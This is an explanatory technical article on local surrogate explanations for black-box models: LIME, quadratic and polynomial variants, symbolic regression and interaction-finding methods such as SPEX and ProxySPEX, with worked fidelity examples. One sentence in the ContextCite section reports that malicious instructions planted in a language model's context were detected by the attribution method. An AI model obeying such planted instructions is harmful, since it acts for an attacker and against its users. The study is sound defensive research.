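# Local surrogate explanations beyond sparse linear models: quadratic terms, interactions, trees, additive curves and supervised neighbourhoods

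## How a local surrogate explains one prediction

A local surrogate is a simple model that imitates a more complicated one near a single input. Many machine-learning models, such as deep neural networks or forests of a thousand decision trees, have too many parameters for anyone to trace how an input led to an output. Someone who wants to know why such a model rejected a particular loan application can treat it as a black box, using only its inputs and outputs. They make small changes to the application, record the black box's output for each, and fit a small, readable model to the results. The small model holds only near that one application, where it can serve as an explanation.

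Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), the best-known method for building a local surrogate, in *Why Should I Trust You?*. In *Which LIME should I trust?*, a survey of LIME's variants, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) counted more than 21,000 papers that had cited it by January 2025. LIME fits a sparse linear model, which is a weighted sum of a few features. This is easy to read, but it can only describe effects that are straight lines and that add up, and a black box may not behave that way even close to one input. Much later work therefore uses more expressive surrogates, with squared terms, products of features, trees or curves. These can follow the black box more closely but are usually harder to read.

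### From an input to a list of coefficients

The features that a black box uses may mean nothing to a reader (a text classifier may represent each word as a long vector of numbers), so LIME first redescribes the input with binary features. Each feature records whether a recognisable piece of the input is present (1) or absent (0). For a text, the pieces are its words. For an image, they are super-pixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours, and LIME switches one off by painting it grey. LIME doesn't use single pixels because changing one hardly ever changes the output. The input being explained has all its pieces present, so its binary features are all 1.

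The next step is to switch off random pieces of the input. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) describes the procedure for text. LIME randomly chooses how many distinct words to delete, then which ones, and removes every occurrence of each. It repeats this 5,000 times by default. The black box returns a number for each shortened text. For a classifier, this number is the probability of one class, and LIME explains each class separately.

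LIME then gives each sample a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original input and σ is the kernel width. The width sets how fast the weights fall with distance, and so how large the neighbourhood is (the samples together with their weights). No good rule exists for choosing the width. For tables of numbers, the software uses 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *LIME* calls choosing the width the method's biggest problem, since a different width can reverse an explanation. In a text example from Mardaoui and Garreau, the coefficient of the word "came" was negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2.

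Finally, LIME fits the surrogate. It picks K features with the Lasso, a form of regression that sets weak coefficients to exactly zero, and then uses least squares to find the coefficients of those K features, which are shown to the reader. A positive coefficient means that the presence of that feature pushed the output up.

In an example from Molnar's chapter, a spam filter for YouTube comments gives "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)" a spam probability of 0.99. In the five shortened versions that Molnar prints, the probability is 0.99 when "channel!" is kept and 0.17 when it is removed, regardless of which other words remain. The surrogate therefore puts its weight on "channel!" and none on "visit" or the smiley. For a harmless comment from the same data, no deletion changes the prediction, so every coefficient is zero.

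Tabular data needs an extra step because a numeric feature, such as a person's age, cannot be absent. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes the default version, which divides each feature's range into four bins with equal shares of the training data. The binary feature is 1 when a sample falls into the same bin as the input being explained. A reader might learn, for example, that "feature 3 lies between 1.5 and 7.8" raised the prediction. Two inputs in the same bins get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, but a small change that moves a feature into another bin can change the explanation completely. Many variants for tabular data skip the bins and fit the surrogate to the raw values.

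The choice of binary features limits what any surrogate can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". The presence or absence of super-pixels cannot explain that label, because the sepia tone is in all of them.

### An objective with an open slot

Formally, LIME looks for the model g that solves

explanation(x) = argmin over g in G of L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

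where f is the black box, π holds the distance weights and Ω is a penalty for complexity. The loss L is the weighted squared error over the samples:

L(f, g, π) = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here z is a sample in the black box's input format and z′ is its binary description. For linear models, Ribeiro and colleagues limit g to K non-zero weights by making Ω infinite above that number. In practice the software minimises only the loss, and the user sets K.

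G, the surrogate family, is the set of models from which the surrogate comes. Ribeiro and colleagues left it open, naming decision trees and rule lists as alternatives to linear models, with the depth of a tree as its complexity, but they used linear models throughout. They also warned that if the black box is highly non-linear even near the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggested estimating the faithfulness of each explanation and using that estimate to choose between families, but left this for future work because linear surrogates did well in their experiments. In one of these, on book and DVD reviews, LIME recovered more than 90% of the words that a transparent classifier used. This is good evidence that LIME finds the right features, but much weaker evidence about the shape of their effects, which the test did not measure.

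*bLIMEy* (short for "build LIME yourself"; Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) splits a surrogate explainer into three interchangeable modules: the interpretable representation, the data sampling and the model that produces the explanation. LIME is one combination among many. A choice in one module can restrict the others. For example, a linear surrogate that works on raw values needs features on a common scale, or their weights are not comparable. Dropping the bins for tabular data also loses some locality, which the sampler then has to make up for.

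Sokol and colleagues illustrate the choice of surrogate family on the "two moons" data, an artificial set of points forming two interlocking crescents, with a random forest as the black box. Near the point they explain, the boundary between the classes bends sharply. A linear surrogate puts part of one crescent on the wrong side, while a small decision tree follows the boundary and gives a readable rule (the class is blue if the first feature is at most 0.265 or the second is above 0.609). They carefully chose this point, so the comparison shows that a tree can do better, but not how often it does.

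### Fidelity and readability

Comparing families takes a measure of how closely a surrogate's outputs match the black box's in the neighbourhood. This is its fidelity, and the literature mostly uses two numbers for it. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, use R²:

R² = 1 − Σ (f(z) − g(z))² / Σ (f(z) − f̄)²

where f̄ is the mean of the black box's outputs over the samples. A value of 1 means a perfect match. A surrogate that always returned f̄ would score 0, and a negative value means that the surrogate does worse than that constant. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, use the root mean squared error instead:

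RMSE = √( (1/m) Σ (f(z) − g(z))² )

over m samples, where lower is better. RMSE is in the units of the output, so an RMSE of 0.05 on a probability is a typical error of five percentage points. The two can disagree about neighbourhoods of different sizes. In a very small neighbourhood the black box barely varies, and even a useless surrogate has a low RMSE, whereas R² compares the error with whatever variation is left.

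Both numbers also depend on which samples are used to compute them. In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) note that, to their knowledge, LIME implementations do not hold out separate test samples. A surrogate can then overfit the perturbations it was trained on, and the risk grows with the flexibility of the surrogate family.

Readability, meaning how easily a person can understand a surrogate and use it to predict what the black box will do, has no such formula. Researchers usually count something instead, such as non-zero weights or levels of a tree. In *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) motivate their cap on length with psychological studies in which people hold about seven separate items in short-term memory but can handle only four or five interacting variables. If this also holds for explanations, a surrogate with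 five separate effects is easier to understand than one in which the same five features interact, although the two would score about the same on a simple count.

### What the coefficients measure

In simple settings, a linear surrogate's coefficients can be related precisely to the black box's gradient, which is the list of its slopes at a point, one for each feature. Each slope is the rate at which the output changes when that feature alone changes. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) derived LIME's coefficients for tabular data when the black box is itself linear, the samples come from a normal distribution and there is no penalty term. With enough samples, each coefficient is close to a value proportional to the black box's slope along that feature, so features that the black box ignores get a coefficient of about zero.

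The proportionality is only rough, because the constant differs between features and depends on the kernel width. Garreau and von Luxburg tested LIME on f = 10x₁ − 10x₂, with eight other features that have no effect on f. The two slopes are equal in size, but the coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1. When they changed the kernel width from 1 to 0.53, the second coefficient became zero, although x₂ mattered as much as before. In this setting, the coefficients are a fair guide to which features matter at most kernel widths, but they don't reliably show how much each feature matters.

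The result is simpler without the bins. In *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) analyse a version of LIME that draws its samples from a normal distribution centred on the input and weights them all equally. In expectation, its coefficients equal the black box's gradient averaged over the neighbourhood, even when the black box is non-linear. For images, Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) find in *What does LIME really see in images?* that a super-pixel's coefficient is roughly the sum of the slopes for all its pixels. They caution that the gradient at one point can mislead when the network is complicated.

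An average of slopes is a sensible summary where the slopes hardly change. But if a feature raises the output in one half of the neighbourhood and lowers it in the other, its average slope can be zero even when its effect is large.

### A worked example

A function of two features is enough to see this happen. Let the black box be

f(u, v) = u + u² + 2uv

and let the input to explain be u = v = 0, where the output is 0. Draw u and v independently and uniformly from −1 to 1, give all samples the same weight, and fit the surrogate to the raw values. The neighbourhood is then a square around the origin. The last term, 2uv, is an interaction: an effect of one feature that depends on the value of another. At u = 0.5, raising v from −1 to 1 adds 2 to the output, and at u = −0.5 the same change subtracts 2.

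Over this square the three terms of f are uncorrelated, so their variances add up. They are 1/3 for u, 4/45 for u² and 4/9 for 2uv, which makes 13/15 in total. The best linear fit by least squares is

g(u, v) = 1/3 + u

It captures the first term completely, replaces u² with its average of 1/3, and misses the interaction because the upward and downward effects cancel. Its R² is (1/3)/(13/15) = 5/13, or 0.385, and its RMSE is √(8/15), or 0.730. A reader would conclude that v is irrelevant, although v matters wherever u is not zero and the interaction accounts for more than half of the variance.

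The surrogate is also wrong at the input it explains, where it returns 1/3 and the black box returns 0. Koriche and colleagues found that LIME systematically fails to match the black box's output at the explained input, and they require their own linear explanations to reproduce it exactly. Meeting that requirement here reduces fidelity, because forcing the surrogate through the origin leaves g = u and lowers R² to 10/39, or 0.256.

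Now shrink the square, so that u and v run from −h to h. The variance of u is h²/3, while the other two terms together have variance 8h⁴/15, which falls much faster. The share of the variance that the best linear fit leaves unexplained is

1.6h² / (1 + 1.6h²)

and the best fit itself is h²/3 + u.

| Half-width h | R² | RMSE | Surrogate's output at the origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.385 | 0.730 | 0.333 |
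| 0.5 | 0.714 | 0.183 | 0.083 |
| 0.25 | 0.909 | 0.046 | 0.021 |
| 0.1 | 0.984 | 0.007 | 0.003 |

At h = 0.25, the same family that failed on the large square reaches an R² of 0.909. The coefficients are still 1 for u and 0 for v, as they are at every width, and they match the gradient of f at the origin. The explanation improved only because it now covers a sixteenth of the original area, where v matters less.

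A smaller neighbourhood is thus one remedy for low fidelity with any smooth black box, since a smooth function is nearly linear over a small enough region. The output of a random forest, however, changes in steps, so a small enough neighbourhood may contain no variation. With LIME's distance weights, a narrow kernel also leaves few samples with much weight, and Mardaoui and Garreau's guarantee of stable coefficients then requires an unreasonable number of queries. The person asking may also want to know what happens further from the original input, for example whether a realistic rise in income would have changed the loan decision.

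The other remedy is to choose the surrogate from a richer family of functions. Han and colleagues prove that however well a surrogate fits one neighbourhood, there is another where its worst error is at least as large as the distance between the black box and the family. Only a family that contains the black box avoids this guaranteed error. In the worked example, a family with terms for u² and uv would contain f, so a single surrogate from it would be exact on every square in the table. That surrogate would have two more terms than u alone, and a reader would have to consider both features at once to use the uv term.

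## QLIME: adding squared terms

The smallest step beyond a linear surrogate is a quadratic one, which lets a feature's effect follow a curve. *QLIME* (Bramhall, Horn and colleagues, 2020) modifies LIME to use a quadratic surrogate. Knab and colleagues classify it as a method for tabular data that changes only the step that fits the surrogate.

### Counting the coefficients

Let dᵢ be the difference between feature i in a sample and the same feature in the explained input. A full quadratic surrogate has the form

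g = b₀ + Σ bᵢdᵢ + Σ cᵢdᵢ² + Σ eᵢⱼdᵢdⱼ

where the last sum covers each pair of different features once. The intercept b₀ is the surrogate's output at the explained input, and the bᵢ are slopes, as in a linear surrogate. The cᵢ bend the effect of each feature, and the eᵢⱼ describe interactions between pairs. Leaving out the products gives an additive model, which is a sum of one curve per feature with no interactions.

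For n features, a linear surrogate has n + 1 coefficients. Adding squares makes it 2n + 1, and adding pairwise products as well makes it (n + 1)(n + 2)/2. With ten features, the counts are 11, 21 and 66. With 50 features, they are 51, 101 and 1,326, and most of the 1,326 are for pairwise products.

Least squares needs at least as many samples as coefficients to have a unique solution, and many more for a stable one. LIME's usual 5,000 samples provide about 76 for each of the full quadratic's 66 coefficients. But if a narrow kernel leaves only 100 samples with much weight, that falls to about 1.5, compared with about nine for the linear surrogate.

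Extra terms lower the error on the fitted samples even when they describe nothing real. If the errors of a linear surrogate with ten features were pure noise, the 55 additional terms would still reduce its mean squared error by a fraction of about 55/(m − 11) for m equally weighted samples. This is 1.1% with 5,000 samples and 5.6% with 1,000. A small improvement therefore means little unless it also appears on fresh samples.

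Overfitting is usually controlled by regularisation, which penalises large coefficients. A ridge penalty shrinks all the coefficients but keeps every term, so the explanation stays long. The Lasso can cut the 65 candidate terms to a handful, but its selection is unreliable when the candidates are strongly correlated. This is one reason to measure features from the explained input. If ages in the neighbourhood run evenly from 30 to 50, the correlation between age and its square is 0.998, but it drops to zero when age is measured from an explained input of 40.

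Squaring LIME's default binary features adds nothing, because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, so a surrogate with squared terms has to use raw values. (Products of different binary features do add something, and SPEX and ProxySPEX use them to find interactions between words.) Switching to raw values can raise fidelity even without squared terms. Garreau and von Luxburg showed that with the default bins, the surrogate's local error generally stays above zero even when the black box is linear. A fair test of squared terms would therefore compare them with a linear surrogate on raw values, because a comparison with binned LIME would also include the effect of removing the bins.

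### Reading slopes and curvature

At the explained input every dᵢ is zero, so the slope along feature i is bᵢ. Together, the slopes estimate the black box's gradient at that point. Some explanations use only the gradient. *Sensitivity based Neural Networks Explanations* (2018), for example, squares each partial derivative of a neural network and rescales the results to add up to 100, giving each feature a percentage.

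Further from the input, the slope along feature i becomes

bᵢ + 2cᵢdᵢ + Σ eᵢⱼdⱼ

The second-order coefficients describe curvature, or how the slopes change. A positive cᵢ makes the slope rise as the feature grows, and a negative one makes it fall. A product coefficient eᵢⱼ is the change in one feature's slope for each unit increase in the other.

Suppose that, for one loan applicant, the surrogate has a slope of 0.02 per thousand pounds of income and a squared coefficient of −0.001. An extra £5,000 of income then adds 0.075 to the approval score, and an extra £10,000 adds 0.1. An extra £20,000 adds nothing, although the slope alone would give 0.4. If there is also a product term of −0.002 between income and debt, the initial slope of income is only 0.01 for an applicant with £5,000 more debt. A single number can therefore no longer describe how much income matters, because its effect depends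 on the size of the change and on the applicant's debt.

QLIME's slopes, like those of a linear surrogate, only approximate the gradient. For example, if a black box returns x³ and we explain it at x = 0 with samples spread evenly from −1 to 1, the true slope is 0, but both the linear and the quadratic surrogate give 0.6. Correcting this requires a cubic term.

### The worked example with second-order terms

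Because f = u + u² + 2uv is itself quadratic, it shows exactly what each group of terms contributes. These are the best fits on the original square (half-width 1):

| Surrogate family | Coefficients | Best fit | R² | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 3 | 1/3 + u | 5/13 = 0.385 | 0.730 |
| Linear and squares | 5 | u + u² | 19/39 = 0.487 | 0.667 |
| Linear and product | 4 | 1/3 + u + 2uv | 35/39 = 0.897 | 0.298 |
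| Full quadratic | 6 | u + u² + 2uv | 1 | 0 |

Adding squared terms alone removes only a sixth of the linear surrogate's mean squared error. This fraction is the same at every width of the square, because the errors from u² and 2uv shrink at the same rate. The resulting surrogate is correct at the origin but still gives v no role. Adding only the product term instead removes five sixths of the error and brings v into the explanation, but this surrogate is still wrong by 1/3 at the origin.

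This ranking depends on the function, which has a strong interaction and a weaker bend, and on the choice of features. Since 2uv = (u + v)²/2 − (u − v)²/2, a surrogate with features u + v and u − v could represent the interaction with squares alone. In practice, nobody knows in advance which kind of term a surrogate needs to approximate a black box near a given input, so leaving out the products to save coefficients relies on interactions being weak there.

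The full quadratic is harder to read. At v = 0, raising u from 0 to 0.5 adds 0.75 to the output. The same change adds 1.75 at v = 1 and subtracts 0.25 at v = −1. A person can work this out from three terms but would struggle with 66.

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos show that, for a smooth black box, a linear surrogate's error in a small neighbourhood of radius r is at least a constant times r² times the size of the Hessian, the table of second derivatives. The worked example follows this pattern, with an RMSE of 0.730h² on a square of half-width h. A full quadratic surrogate can also match the second derivatives, so its error shrinks at least as fast as r³ if the black box is smooth enough. Halving the radius then divides the linear error by about four and the quadratic error by about eight. In a small neighbourhood, a full quadratic should therefore remove nearly all of the error that a linear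 surrogate leaves.

### QLIME on staffing data

Bramhall and colleagues found a much smaller gain. They used data from a global staffing company and a black box that predicts whether a candidate's job placement will succeed. QLIME improved on LIME's mean squared error by 3.8% for successful predictions and 2.9% for unsuccessful ones. If these are relative reductions, the RMSE fell by 1.9% and 1.5%, and a linear surrogate's R² of 0.6 would rise to about 0.615.

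The 3.8% reduction suggests that most of the linear surrogate's error had a shape that quadratic terms don't capture. It does not show that the black box was almost linear near these candidates. If the black box were smooth and almost linear there, the linear surrogate's small remaining error would consist mostly of curvature and interactions, and a full quadratic would remove most of it.

Several explanations are plausible. The output of a tree-based black box changes in steps, which a parabola fits hardly better than a line. Personnel records often contain many categories, such as job type or region, and squaring a yes-or-no column adds nothing. Squared terms also don't capture interactions, which may matter a great deal in matching people to jobs (experience in one trade is worth little in another). The neighbourhood may also have been so wide that the output rose and fell more than once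 within it.

Overfitting could also explain some of the gain. If the error was measured on the samples used for fitting, then by the estimate above, adding 55 useless terms with 1,000 samples would produce a larger improvement than either of the two that Bramhall and colleagues report.

Results on one dataset show that QLIME runs and that its error can be lower than LIME's, but not how the gain varies with the type of black box, the number of features or the width of the neighbourhood. Bramhall and colleagues call QLIME a proof of concept. Many other papers also compare a new LIME variant only with standard LIME, and Knab and colleagues found no available code for about half of the variants in their survey. As a result, hardly anything is known about how QLIME would compare with a small tree or a spline on the same predictions.

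### PALE: a polynomial reduced to its slopes

*Towards Polynomial Adaptive Local Explanations for Healthcare Classifiers*, by Duell, Fan and Seisenberger, introduces PALE, a method inspired by QLIME that chooses the polynomial's degree for each input. PALE fits polynomials of several degrees with a ridge penalty and keeps the one with the lowest RMSE. It then takes that polynomial's partial derivative with respect to each feature and ranks the features by the absolute value of the derivative, so the reader sees one number per feature, as with LIME.

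This compromise is attractive because the explanation stays short even when the polynomial is complicated, but it hides the curvature. In the worked example, the derivatives at the origin equal the linear surrogate's coefficients, so v again looks irrelevant. The linear surrogate's slopes already equal the derivatives whenever the black box is quadratic and the samples lie symmetrically around the input.

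PALE helps more when the samples are not centred on the input being explained. Duell and colleagues describe LIME as drawing its perturbations around the mean of the dataset, which may be far from the person whose prediction is being explained. Suppose the black box returns u², the samples are evenly spaced from −1 to 1, and the input is u = 0.8. With equal weights, a linear surrogate has a slope of 0, while a quadratic surrogate has the correct derivative at that input, 1.6.

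PALE also lets the user set a minimum precision γ between 0 and 1, and withholds the explanation if the surrogate's output at the explained input differs from the black box's by more than 1 − γ. This filter is useful but guarantees little, because it checks the surrogate only at that input. In the worked example, the surrogate u + u² would pass even at γ = 1, although its R² is only 0.487.

Duell and colleagues tested PALE on lung cancer records from the Simulacrum, a synthetic dataset derived from anonymised English patient data. The black box, an XGBoost model made up of many decision trees, predicted whether a patient would survive for more than six months. Across 25 patients, the RMSE fell as the degree of the polynomial rose.

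That result is less informative than it looks, because Duell and colleagues measured the error on the same samples they used to fit the surrogate. Every quadratic is also a cubic with some coefficients at zero, so a least-squares cubic can never fit those samples worse than a quadratic does, and a light ridge penalty changes this only slightly. Choosing the degree by this error therefore favours the highest degree tested. The records have 23 features, so a cubic with all its product terms has 2,600 coefficients. Duell and colleagues acknowledge that the polynomials may overfit despite the penalty.

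The explanations also changed with the degree. For one patient, the quadratic ranked body weight among the most important features, while the cubic ranked the cancer registration code first. That code is a category written as a number (301 for this patient), so a rate of change along it is hard to interpret. Duell and colleagues also compared the signs of the derivatives with those from separate logistic regressions, one for each feature. The signs agreed for 11 of the 23 features (48%) with the quadratic and 15 (65%) with the cubic. Random signs would agree about half the time. The cubic was also closer to the output of SHAP, another popular explanation method, but this again concerns a single patient, and two explanations can agree even if neither is faithful to the black box.

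### Formulas found by search

Symbolic regression searches for a formula that combines features, constants and operations such as multiplication or division, rather than fitting a polynomial with a fixed set of terms. *Applying Genetic Programming to Improve Interpretability in Machine Learning Models* (Ferreira, Guimarães and Silva, 2020) uses it for local surrogates in a method called GPX. Genetic programming starts with a population of random formulas, scores each by how well it matches the black box on samples around the input, and repeatedly recombines and alters the better ones. The best formula may leave out unneeded features, and its partial derivatives give local importances, much as in PALE.

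In one of Ferreira and colleagues' two-feature illustrations of GPX, the search returned x₁ + x₀ + 9.558, which is linear. This is an advantage over a full quadratic, which has all its terms whether or not they are useful. They tested GPX on 20 datasets, with random forests, neural networks and support vector machines as black boxes, and found that it approximated them better than LIME or a decision tree did. This is far broader evidence than exists for QLIME. But the search is random, so two runs on the same input may return different formulas.

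More recent work has continued in this direction. Fong and Motani introduced SLIME in 2025, which *SymTorch* (2026) describes as a method similar to LIME with symbolic surrogates in place of linear ones. SymTorch is a software library that replaces parts of neural networks with formulas, and it includes an implementation of SLIME. The samples are a mix of the input's nearest neighbours in the real data and synthetic points around it. The search minimises

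Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² over synthetic points + M · Σ (f(z) − g(z))² over real neighbours

where M sets how much the real neighbours count. Their number also sets the size of the neighbourhood, because the spread of the synthetic points depends on the spread of the neighbours.

SymTorch's demonstration *SupraLocal Interpretable Model Agnostic Explanations (SLIME)* explains a small neural network that separates two interlocking spirals. The search used 50 real neighbours and 10,000 synthetic points, and returned a list of formulas of increasing complexity. One of the simplest predicts class 1 when x₀ is above 5.84 and class 0 otherwise. Its squared error is more than 99.99% lower than that of a constant prediction. The software still selected a longer formula because its error was exactly zero. That formula predicts class 1 when (0.049 cos(x₁) + 0.540) · x₀ is above 2.907.

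The demonstration claims that SLIME is no less interpretable than LIME. *Improving Local Fidelity Through Sampling and Modeling Nonlinearity* (2025), which uses splines, is more cautious about non-linear surrogates, noting that quadratic models can raise fidelity but may be harder to interpret. The selected formula supports this caution, since few readers could explain the role of the cosine of x₁. But the list also contains the simple threshold on x₀, which a reader can use instead if a tiny error is acceptable.

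## SPEX and ProxySPEX: adding interactions between words

When features only record whether a word is present, squared terms add nothing, but interactions can add a lot because words often change one another's effects.

An interaction surrogate over binary features adds up coefficients for sets of words:

g(S) = sum of a(T) over every set T whose words are all in S

Here S is the set of words left in the text, so the coefficient a(T) contributes only when every word in T is still there. The coefficient of the empty set is the intercept, those of one-word sets are the effects that a linear surrogate also has, and those of larger sets are the interactions. For two words, the interaction term is the coefficient times the product of their binary features, as in a full quadratic surrogate.

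### "Not bad"

Suppose that a classifier gives the phrase "not bad" a probability of 0.8 of being positive. Masking one or both words gives three more outputs:

| Words kept | Black box | Best additive fit | With one interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" and "bad" | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| "bad" | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| "not" | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| neither | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

With equal weights, the best additive fit is 0.3, plus 0.3 if "not" is present. "Bad" gets an effect of zero because it lowers the output by 0.4 on its own and raises it by 0.4 next to "not", and the fit averages the two. The fit misses every output by 0.2, and its R² is 0.36. The same averaging hid v in the worked example.

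Adding an interaction between "not" and "bad" fixes this. The surrogate becomes 0.5, minus 0.1 for "not", minus 0.4 for "bad", plus 0.8 if both are present. The fit is perfect only because four coefficients can reproduce any four outputs, but a reader can now see that "bad" is negative by itself and that "not" reverses its effect. Switching from probabilities to another increasing scale, such as log-odds, would not have made the additive model fit, because "bad" would still lower the output without "not" and raise it with "not".

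### Finding a few sets among millions

A text of 1,000 words contains 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million triples. LIME's usual 5,000 samples are far too few for least squares to fit a coefficient for every pair. The Lasso can select from more candidates than there are samples, but it needs a column for each candidate, so pairs alone would require a table of about 2.5 billion entries. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) note in *SPEX* that earlier methods for scoring interactions list all the candidate sets and become impractical at about 20 features.

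SPEX (Spectral Explainer) avoids the list by assuming that only a few sets matter. It starts by writing the surrogate in another form. Let s be −1 for a word that is present and +1 for a word that is masked. The black box's four outputs for "not bad" are then

0.45 − 0.15 · s(not) + 0.2 · s(not) · s(bad)

This is the Fourier form. If each word has an even chance of being masked, the terms are uncorrelated, and each term's squared coefficient is the variance it contributes. The interaction contributes 0.04 of the total 0.0625, or 64%, which is the share the additive fit missed.

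To find the large coefficients, SPEX draws eight random groups of words, each containing about half the words in the text. It starts with every word masked and flips whole groups, unmasking their masked words and masking their visible ones. The 256 combinations of groups give 256 versions of the text to send to the black box. Two sets of words are indistinguishable in these versions if, for every group, both sets share an odd number of words with it or both share an even number. A Fourier transform of the 256 outputs therefore gives 256 sums, each adding up the coefficients of indistinguishable sets. Because large coefficients are rare, many sums contain only one large coefficient.

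SPEX still has to identify the set that coefficient belongs to. It repeats the 256 queries several times, each time flipping one extra pattern of words in all of them. A coefficient changes sign if the pattern contains an odd number of words from its set. In the "not bad" example, flipping "not" changes the sign of both coefficients, while flipping "bad" changes only the interaction's. The sign changes across several patterns identify the set. SPEX takes its patterns from an error-correcting code, as used in digital communications, so it can often recover the set even when smaller coefficients in the same sum have corrupted some of the signs. It then subtracts the coefficient from the other sums, which may leave another large coefficient alone in its sum, and continues until it finds no more.

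For a 1,000-word text, Kang and colleagues used 55 patterns plus the unflipped version, and three independent choices of groups, which makes 3 × 256 × 56 = 43,008 queries. This is less than a tenth of the number of word pairs, even though the search also covers sets of up to about five words.

### How much fidelity SPEX adds

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on 160 film reviews, with words as features and a small sentiment classifier (DistilBERT) as the black box. They also used 100 examples from each of two question-answering datasets. HotpotQA answers draw on several Wikipedia articles, and the features were sentences. DROP answers require counting or arithmetic on a passage, and the features were words. The black box for both was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and its output measured how likely the original answer still was after masking.

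The table gives R² on 10,000 fresh random masks per input. The linear column gives the score for the better of LIME and an equally weighted linear fit. The pairs column gives the score for a surrogate with a coefficient for every pair, where one was feasible.

| Data and length | Linear | All pairs | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Reviews, 256–511 words | 0.62 | – | 0.76 |
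| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | – | 0.71 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| DROP, 256–511 words | 0.44 | – | 0.48 |
| HotpotQA, 16–31 sentences | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | – | 0.63 |

Interactions matter here, but on the shorter texts pairs provide most of the gain, and SPEX adds little beyond them. Its advantage is that it still works on long texts, which have too many pairs to list, though the gains there are smaller. On long DROP passages, it explains only four percentage points more of the variance than a linear fit.

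The largest gap in the results, 0.87 against 0.38, is for HotpotQA examples with 8 to 15 sentences. It is better evidence that the linear fit is weak than that SPEX is strong. Fifteen sentences have only 32,768 possible masks, and SPEX made 16,128 to 21,504 queries at these lengths, so its queries had already covered many of the test masks.

The neighbourhood also gives all masks equal weight, so a random mask of a 400-word review nearly always removes between 170 and 230 words. A surrogate that predicts the output well for these fragments may do worse on a review with three words missing, which is closer to what most people have in mind when they ask about a prediction.

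### ProxySPEX: reading interactions off boosted trees

Tens of thousands of queries per explanation is a lot for a large model. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, used fewer queries by exploiting the tendency of large coefficients to form a hierarchy in the interactions that SPEX had found. When they dropped one word from a set with a large coefficient, the remaining set also had a large coefficient more than 80% of the time, both for film reviews and for captioned images.

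Decision trees are good at finding such hierarchies. ProxySPEX masks words at random, queries the black box, and fits gradient-boosted trees (a sum of trees, each correcting the errors of those before it) to the outputs. It then computes the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly and keeps the largest. About 200 coefficients were enough to preserve the fidelity of the ensemble. A final regression re-estimates the remaining coefficients if doing so lowers the cross-validation error. The reader sees only these coefficients, whereas in LIMEtree the tree itself is the explanation.

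A tree's coefficients can be computed by combining the two branches at each split. For each set of words, half the sum of the branches' coefficients stays with that set, and half the difference, masked minus present, goes to the set enlarged by the splitting word. For example, a tree might split on "not" and then on "bad". With "not" masked, the outputs are 0.5 when "bad" is masked and 0.1 when it is present, giving a constant of 0.3 and a coefficient of 0.2 for "bad". With "not" present, the corresponding outputs of 0.4 and 0.8 give 0.6 and −0.2. Combining the two branches gives 0.45 for the constant, −0.15 for "not", 0 for "bad" and 0.2 for the pair, as in the Fourier form above.

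The same tree shows why the method needs a hierarchy. The fitting procedure chooses one split at a time, according to how much it reduces the error. Splitting on "bad" first would not reduce the error, but splitting on "not" does, and splitting on "bad" then reduces it further in both branches. If "not" had no average effect either, neither word would look worth splitting on, and the tree could miss the pair. Butler and colleagues confirmed this weakness in a simulation where boosted trees did poorly when the effects came from ten random sets of five features and smaller sets had no effects.

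The main tests of ProxySPEX used film reviews and DROP passages of 256 to 512 words, HotpotQA examples of 64 to 128 sentences, and captioned photographs, with image patches and caption words as features. On 1,000 fresh masks per input, ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful than a linear surrogate fitted with the Lasso. ProxySPEX kept improving as the number of queries grew, but the linear surrogate stopped, which suggests that its remaining error came from missing interactions rather than too few samples. SPEX needed roughly ten times as many queries to match ProxySPEX on the reviews and captions. ProxySPEX still needs many queries, with budgets from about 6,900 to 27,700 for a 400-word review.

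Butler and colleagues also used each surrogate to choose a few features whose removal should change the output most, then removed them from the original input. Removing the features chosen with ProxySPEX changed the output by over 20% more than removing those chosen with the Lasso. This is reassuring because the test uses nearly complete inputs, whereas R² was measured on texts with half their words missing.

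### When a linear surrogate is enough

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) were more favourable to linear surrogates in *ContextCite*, which traces a language model's statement back to the sentences in its context that caused it. The method removes random halves of the context, records the log-odds of the original statement, and fits a linear surrogate with the Lasso. In one example, 32 queries were enough for a 98-sentence context about Antarctica. Two sentences accounted for nearly all of the response, and the effect of removing both was about the sum of the effects of removing each alone.

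Across three datasets and two language models, ContextCite with 32 queries matched or beat attention weights, gradients, text similarity and deleting one sentence at a time. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted malicious instructions in the context, the planted text received the highest score in 85% to 99% of cases, depending on the attack. ContextCite needs few queries because a statement usually depends on few sentences, and the number of queries the Lasso needs grows only logarithmically with the length of the context.

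Much of the disagreement with SPEX arises because the two papers used different measures. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested whether the scores ranked the effects of removals correctly and whether the top sentences mattered. The SPEX paper used R², which also penalises errors in the size of an effect. On HotpotQA, which both papers use, a linear surrogate identifies important sentences well but leaves about half of the variance unexplained.

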